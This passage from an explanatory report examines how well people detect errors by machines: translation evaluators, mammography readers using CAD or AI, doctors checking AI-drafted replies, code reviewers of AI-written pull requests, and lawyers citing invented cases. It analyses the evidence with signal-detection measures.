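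Freitag and colleagues also had professionals mark every error and grade its severity, usually counting five points for a major error and one for a minor error. By this measure, human translations scored far better than machine translations in both German and English. For Chinese into English, the resulting ranking was negatively correlated with the contest's ranking. Expertise was only part of the reason, because the contest's crowd workers had also compared each output with a human translation instead of the Chinese source.

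Experts also differ from one another. The six professionals who marked errors in the German translations reviewed similar amounts of work from each system, but their average penalties ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 points per segment (roughly a sentence). The harshest may have noticed more errors or judged them more severely. Finding out which would require translations with known errors, like the code with planted defects in which advanced programmers did better than beginners.

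### How WMT collects judgements now

WMT has since adopted much of what the critics asked for. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators judged translations in the context of whole documents. For most language pairs, they used error span annotation, in which they highlighted each error, marked it as major or minor, and scored the passage from 0 to 100.

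Human translations no longer do as well under the better conditions as they did in 2018, and were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. We can therefore conclude little about current systems from the evidence that overturned the first claim of parity. Some current systems can translate a whole document at once and may be less likely to translate an app's name in three different ways.

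WMT (2026) planned a "contrastive" version for 2026, in which annotators see several translations of the same document together. *In the Blind* (2026) analyses the released judgements and counts 383 annotators and 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the contrastive version with professional translators working from English into Japanese. Those who saw three translations at once took 53.7 seconds per passage, against 77.8 for those who saw one at a time, and their scores agreed more closely. But they also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, and gave all ten systems higher average scores. Perhaps comparison stopped them from marking things that weren't wrong, but they may equally have become more lenient, or missed more because they were working faster. The closer agreement doesn't settle this, because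 annotators who overlook the same error also agree.

### More minutes, more errors marked

Extra time helps when it gives a checker more evidence. If each minute of checking adds equally informative, independent evidence, d′ grows with the square root of the time spent. A checker with a d′ of 0.5 after one minute would reach 1 after four minutes and 2 after 16. If they didn't favour either answer, their accuracy on single outputs would rise from 60% to 69% to 84%. In practice, the gains are likely to shrink faster than this, since someone who doesn't know a word's second meaning won't learn it by rereading the sentence.

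A shortage of time can change the criterion too. Suppose a checker normally flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, but has time to read only half of the outputs and accepts the rest unread. The rates fall to 40% and 5%. The checker's d′ drops from 2.12 to 1.39, and the criterion c rises from 0.22 to 0.95. The checker appears less able and more trusting, although they judge the outputs they read as well as before.

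The English–Russian figures come from *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), in which two new groups annotated seven machine translations and one human translation of passages from the 2024 contest. One group, made up of in-house evaluators, used nearly the same method as the contest's annotators. The other, made up of 13 linguists, worked without time pressure and used a new method with five grades of severity, which the table converts into major and minor.

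| Annotators | Median time per passage | Errors marked | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest annotators | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 | 1.66 |
| Professional linguists | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 | 2.59 |

Nearly all of the increase in major errors marked came between the first group and the second. The linguists spent almost four minutes more than the in-house evaluators and marked only 0.06 more major errors per passage, along with about one more minor error. They also marked 0.33 errors too slight to count as minor. The extra time may not be worth paying for if someone only needs to know whether a translation is safe to use.

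Popov and colleagues conclude that choosing good annotators may matter even more than the method, because the first two groups used nearly the same method. But those groups also differed more than fourfold in time spent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of time. The linguists differed from both groups in training, time and method at once.

Popov and colleagues ranked the eight translations by marked errors and found four statistically distinct groups with the contest annotations, five with the in-house annotations and eight with the linguists'. Extra marks placed at random would not have separated the translations more finely, so some of them must reflect real differences. This suggests better sensitivity, but a lower threshold for marking something probably contributed too, and its effect can't be measured without translations known to be correct.

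In Parrish and colleagues' one-turn debate study, changing only the time limit made almost no difference, but even the longest limit, two minutes, is little time for a long story.

### Thinking before the advice arrives

Time may help more if people spend it before they see the machine's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 online workers. From photos of meals, the workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

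Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first. In one, they made their own choice and could revise it after seeing the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image. In the third, the advice appeared only if they clicked for it. A comparison group had no AI. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to replace.

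| | No AI | Advice at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The designs that made people think reduced the harm from bad advice, but people without any AI still did far better on the questions where the AI was wrong. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the results don't show that deciding first works better than a 30-second wait. The wait only delayed the advice, and people could take as long as they liked to check it afterwards.

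A quarter of the questions had wrong advice, so the published averages imply that, when the advice was correct, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and about 67% of the time if they were made to think first. If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit and rejecting correct advice as a false alarm, the hit rate rose from 36% to 52% with forced thinking, and the false-alarm rate rose from 28% to 33%. As a rough estimate, d′, which measures how well people tell wrong advice from correct advice, was about 0.2 with immediate advice and 0.5 with forced thinking, while c, which measures reluctance to reject advice, fell from about 0.5 to 0.2. People became more willing to reject both correct and wrong advice. They may also have become better at telling the two apart, but a difference in d′ of that size could be due to chance.

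The designs that forced people to think also had drawbacks. Participants found them more complex, and tended to do worse on wrong advice when they trusted or liked the system more. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised scores on the full task, which included choosing the substitute, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. For everyone else, the rise from 3% to 6% was not statistically significant.

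In the experiments of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, pricing the apartments before seeing the model also helped people who could see its formula. This comparison is between separate experiments, so it is weaker evidence than random assignment within one. In their main result, people corrected a large mistake less when they could see the formula, which shows that more information can make detection worse. The formula may have lowered sensitivity by drawing attention away from the odd apartment, or people may have trusted a visible formula more. The study has no hit and false-alarm rates to distinguish these explanations.

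Newer AI tools often show a plan of the steps they will take, which gives people something to check before they read the result. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested prompts for checking these plans in a study of 214 people doing AI-assisted writing tasks. Before reviewing a draft, one group answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, a second considered how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

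The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort. Combining them with the what-if questions was no improvement and may have been harmful. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so choosing a safeguard by user preference would have led to the less effective one. It is less clear why the assumption questions worked. Looking for assumptions could expose a specific flaw in the plan, which would raise sensitivity, or it could just make people more doubtful, which would shift the criterion. Lower overreliance fits both explanations, and separating them requires knowing how often the same questions lead people to reject a sound plan.

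## Do laboratory results hold in working conditions?

Laboratory results hold only partly, and a laboratory score can be too high or too low. In mammography, where researchers have compared the two settings most directly, some studies found that experts did better in the laboratory and another found that they did better in the clinic. In a typical experiment, participants may do a substitute task, such as predicting a machine's output, instead of making the decision the machine is supposed to help with. Even when they make that decision, they may do so without their usual tools, records and interruptions. Unlike people at work, they face no consequences for mistakes and can't choose not to look at an output.

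### Predicting an AI and deciding with one

Replacing a stand-in task with the real decision can change the result even if little else changes. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of explanation using photos of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on each plate, and was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

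In the stand-in task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real decision task, 65 other people saw the AI's recommendation and judged the fat content themselves.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Judged the fat correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judged the fat correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

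When making decisions, people caught more of the AI's errors with the similar plates than with the ingredient list, but this advantage did not appear in the prediction task. The prediction task's results on preference were also misleading. Most people preferred the similar plates when predicting but the ingredient list when deciding, even though they caught fewer errors with the list.

Each question had only two answers, so anyone who answered correctly when the AI was wrong must have rejected its advice. With similar plates, the hit rate was therefore 63% and the false-alarm rate 22%, which gives a d′ of 1.10 and a criterion of 0.22. With the ingredient list, d′ was 0.83 and the criterion 0.46. These and the section's other conversions were calculated for this report. The list seems to have made people more willing to accept the AI's advice and perhaps worse at judging it.

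Photos of similar plates could make a mistake obvious to participants who looked at them. When the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, for example, the four photos plainly didn't match the plate. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but can skip it and follow the advice when making a decision. When the researchers asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding, eight preferred the similar plates, as most people in the prediction task had. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention than usual.

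The task meant to represent a real decision was still an online quiz with nothing at stake. Participants without any AI were right only 46% of the time, so they had little knowledge to help them spot bad advice. Each person also saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, though the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

### The same mammograms, read twice

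Radiology provides better evidence on whether laboratory results hold at work, because screening programmes keep records of each radiologist's decisions and, often, of who turned out to have cancer. In a 2008 study, Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists each reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of the nine had seen. Both groups contained more cancers than usual. The researchers compared the radiologists' decisions about which women to call back with the original clinical decisions.

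The radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = .035, meaning a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time if the settings were equivalent). They also differed less from one another in the clinic (P < .01).

Radiologists may have taken more care in the clinic because a mistake there could harm a real patient. Habit could explain why they also performed more alike there. Radiologists often work to a target for how many women they call back, which leads colleagues to use similar criteria, and that target doesn't apply in a laboratory.

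The radiologists in the 2008 study may also have had more information in the clinic. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that software marked suspicious areas for them only in the clinic. A woman's earlier mammograms can also help, because they show whether a suspicious area is new. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most studies have found that earlier images reduce false alarms without changing the share of cancers found. An experiment that leaves them out will therefore tend to overstate how often radiologists raise false alarms in the clinic.

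Soh and colleagues tried to keep the information the same. Ten expert readers from an Australian screening programme each reread 200 of their own cases. Five had the earlier images and took the test both in their usual workplace and in a laboratory set up to resemble it. The other five read in the laboratory without the earlier images. Overall accuracy tended to be higher in the tests than in the original clinical work, but the differences in hit rates and false alarms were not statistically significant.

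The study concluded that test sets can describe clinical work reasonably well for a group of readers, based on a measure of agreement called Kendall's W. With earlier images, W was 0.72 in the workplace and 0.73 in the laboratory, and without them it was 0.69. These values look higher than they are. With only two readings to compare, W is related to the average rank correlation r by

W = (1 + r) / 2

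so two unrelated readings give a W of 0.5. The reported values correspond to correlations of 0.44, 0.46 and 0.38. But when five other experts read one set of cases twice under identical test conditions, W was 0.77, a correlation of only 0.54. Much of the disagreement between test and clinic was therefore ordinary inconsistency, which would appear even if nothing about the setting changed.

How the researchers chose cases could also explain why readers did better in the tests. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, so the clinical hit rate on a full set was fixed at 50%. Five of the ten sets had fewer missed cancers because the records didn't contain enough. Suppose a reader has a 70% chance of catching each cancer in a full set on any reading. On a second reading, the reader would catch about 14 of the 20, and the hit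 rate would rise from 50% to 70% without any change in ability or effort. The comparison of repeated test readings can't rule this out, because both readings took place after the cases had been selected.

Where radiologists take a test seems to have little effect on their performance. *Radiologist Self-training* (Lewis, Borecky and colleagues, 2022) analysed 562 readings of test sets by 335 Australian radiologists, some at their own workplaces and others at conference workshops. A third of the cases in each set were cancers. Overall performance did not differ significantly between the two settings, nor did it among 13 radiologists who took tests in both. Experienced screening radiologists did better at workshops and less specialised ones did better at work, but these comparisons mostly involved different people. All the radiologists also knew they were taking a test, which may matter more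 than the location.

### Do the best test-takers do best at work?

Test scores can roughly match a group's average performance in practice without identifying its best performers. In *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017) compared 83 American radiologists' test scores with their records in practice. Each test contained about 110 mammograms, of which 15 or 30 showed cancer.

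On average, radiologists taking the tests found 72% to 83% of the cancers, depending on the test. The radiologists who had originally read the same mammograms in the clinic, most of whom were not in the study, had found 73% to 83%. But the correlation between individual radiologists' hit rates on the test and in their own clinical work was 0.46 for the tests with fewer, harder cancers and close to zero for the tests with 30 cancers.

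Small samples explain some of this weakness. The clinical records contained an average of 26 cancers per radiologist, so a hit rate of 87% has a margin of error of about 13 points. A hit rate of 75% on a test with 15 cancers has a margin of about 22 points. If luck accounted for half of the variation in each score, even a perfect correlation between radiologists' true abilities on the test and in the clinic would appear as 0.5. That could explain the result on the harder tests, but not why the tests with twice as many cancers, which should have been more reliable, predicted clinical performance worse. Miglioretti and colleagues conclude that tests reflect practice better when cancer is less common and harder to see.

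These readers were looking for cancers rather than a machine's errors. The studies show that information, case selection and perhaps consequences can change experts' scores, and there is no obvious reason people who check machines would be exempt. However, the size and direction of the change may well be different for them. A radiologist who reads a mammogram unaided forms an opinion from the image, but someone checking an AI may already have seen a confident answer. Earlier images help radiologists notice change, but someone checking a chatbot's summary has no clear equivalent. The same limitation applies to Evans and colleagues' comparison of hospital and laboratory, in which radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic.

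### When software marks the mammogram

From the late 1990s, American radiologists could use computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram, typically after they had looked at it themselves. The software could err by marking harmless tissue or by leaving a cancer unmarked.

Early laboratory results were encouraging. In a 2000 study, Warren Burhenne and colleagues collected earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with cancer. A panel of radiologists judged that 115 of the cancers had been visible enough to act on, and the software marked 89 of these (77%). If radiologists had acted on every correct mark, they would have missed far fewer cancers. But the study measured only what the software marked, not whether radiologists would have picked out the useful marks from the useless ones.

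If detection software puts two false marks on each mammogram, and four women in 1,000 have cancer, radiologists will see about 500 false marks for every cancer. They can easily get into the habit of dismissing marks.

Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied CAD in use at American clinics. After seven clinics adopted it, the share of cancers found rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which was not statistically significant, while the share of healthy women called back rose significantly, from 9.8% to 12.8%. Calculated from those rates, d′ was 2.15 before adoption and 2.13 after, and the criterion fell from 0.22 to 0.07. On these figures, CAD made radiologists more willing to call women back but no better at recognising who had cancer. But when the researchers analysed the radiologists' graded assessments, they found that overall accuracy fell.

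A later and larger study didn't find a benefit either, which suggests that the earlier result wasn't only due to radiologists still learning to use the software. Lehman and colleagues (2015) analysed about 626,000 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and called back almost the same share of healthy women. Radiologists who sometimes worked with CAD and sometimes without found a significantly lower share of cancers with it. They may have relied on the software to mark anything important, but clinics did not assign CAD at random, so other differences could have contributed.

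A laboratory study of AI advice also gives reason for concern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the supposed AI rating was correct and 45% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were correct 80% and 20% of the time, respectively.

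Current AI has nonetheless done well in real screening programmes. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read the mammogram. In results published in 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. In results from 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the standard group. The second difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the AI did not cause more cancers to be missed.

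MASAI and the laboratory study of wrong ratings can both be right, because MASAI measured the combined performance of radiologists and software. If the software improves enough, the two together will find more cancers even if radiologists seldom catch the software's mistakes.

A German study of more than 460,000 women, published by Eisemann and colleagues in 2025, comes closer to measuring the machine errors that people catch. Radiologists sent thousands of women for further assessment even though the AI had labelled their mammograms as normal, and found 20 cancers that the AI had missed. The software also warned radiologists when they had passed a mammogram that it classified as highly suspicious, and these warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Calculating the rate at which radiologists caught the AI's errors would also require the number of cancers that both had passed as normal, some of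 which come to light only years later.

### AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors who answer patients' messages increasingly have an AI-written draft to start from. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check these drafts, using a simulated inbox instead of isolated questions. Twenty primary care doctors replied to patients using AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

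The simulation was more realistic than a quiz in which the doctor's only job is to mark drafts right or wrong. Checking was part of a larger task, and a doctor who wanted to finish could press "send" without checking. But the patients were fictional, so the doctors had no memory of them. A family doctor who knows that a patient stopped taking a drug last month might immediately notice the error in a draft that recommends continuing it. The same doctor might also read less carefully with a full waiting room than in a study.

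Doctors handling real inboxes can also ignore the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. In the live pilots, doctors seldom used the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing. If doctors used one faulty draft in five and missed the error in two-thirds of those, about 13% of faulty drafts would reach patients uncorrected, compared with 67% if doctors used every draft. The risk could rise as the drafts improve, because doctors may use more of them and expect fewer mistakes.

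### AI-written code and the limits of review

In most experiments, participants have to look at every output, but software companies don't guarantee that anyone will. A programmer usually submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague can comment on or approve before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI.

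By the end, about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-written. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review on average.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
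| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reviewers can't catch errors in code they don't open. If they found half of the defects in the code they reviewed, the fall in coverage alone would reduce the share of all defects found from 44.5% to 34%. If only reviewers who left a comment had read the code closely enough to find anything, the share would fall from 19.5% to 10.5%. In both cases, the detection rate in an experiment that measured the reviewers' skill would be 50% before and after the fall in coverage.

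Other evidence suggests this company is not unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of it. Human comments per line of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, even on code with no sign of AI use. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people and AI together were closed without an explicit review.

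When people do review AI-written code, they may spend more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. At the company, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size, and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. The number of rounds did not change. This suggests that people can review less of the code while taking more care over what they do review, though longer discussions don't prove that they found more errors.

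### Why stable revert rates are only weakly reassuring

At He and colleagues' company, the revert rate (the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change) declined slightly. One might expect it to rise if reviewers were letting through many more defects. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These findings are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but we can infer little from them about how many errors reviewers caught.

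Let e be the share of changes that contain a defect, H the share of those defects that reviewers catch, and q the chance that a defect they miss eventually leads someone to undo the change. Then

revert rate = e × (1 − H) × q

If 10% of changes are defective, reviewers catch 60% of the defects, and a quarter of the missed defects lead to a revert, the revert rate is 1%. If reviewers catch only 20% of the defects and an eighth of the missed ones lead to a revert, the rate is still 1%, although reviewers are catching a third as many defects. The share of defects caught in review and the share of missed defects that lead to a revert could well fall together, because developers who read less of the code before it ships may also notice fewer problems afterwards. The revert rate could also stay at 1% because AI was writing code with fewer defects.

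Rapid growth in pull requests also lowers the revert rate, because a revert in April may undo a change from February but is divided by April's much larger number of pull requests. Reverts per developer did increase at the company, but more slowly than the number of pull requests. He and colleagues also caution that reverts miss defects that developers repair in other ways, as well as code that works but is hard to maintain. The AI label may also have gone disproportionately to safer changes.

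### Invented citations in court

Court filings show that people sometimes miss a machine's errors even when checking is easy. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, lawyers cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public list of similar cases worldwide, had recorded more than 500 by late 2025.

A lawyer can usually expose an invented case by looking it up in a legal database, so most of the invented cases that lawyers have cited probably went unnoticed because nobody checked. Lawyers might catch almost every invented case in a laboratory test that asked them to verify a list of citations, but that result would be weak evidence of how many they catch when working under deadline.

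The list of cases can't provide a detection rate, because it counts misses but not catches. Suppose lawyers filed 500 documents with invented citations. If they had removed invented citations from another 4,500 before filing, they would have caught the problem 90% of the time, but if they had done so in only 125, the rate would be 20%. Most catches go unrecorded, since a lawyer who deletes a false citation has no reason to report it. The count of misses is incomplete too, because it includes only those that an opponent or judge noticed and a court mentioned. It can also rise when lawyers use AI more or opponents check more carefully, even if lawyers are getting better at catching errors.

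A law firm could estimate its own detection rate by recording the false citations it removes and having someone independently recheck a random sample of those it files. Suppose it removes 45 in a year, and a recheck of one in ten filed citations finds two more. That would suggest about 20 got through in total, so the firm caught 45 of 65, or 69%. But with only two misses in the sample, the true rate could be from about 38% to 95%. The rarer the errors that get through, the more citations the firm has to recheck to narrow that range.
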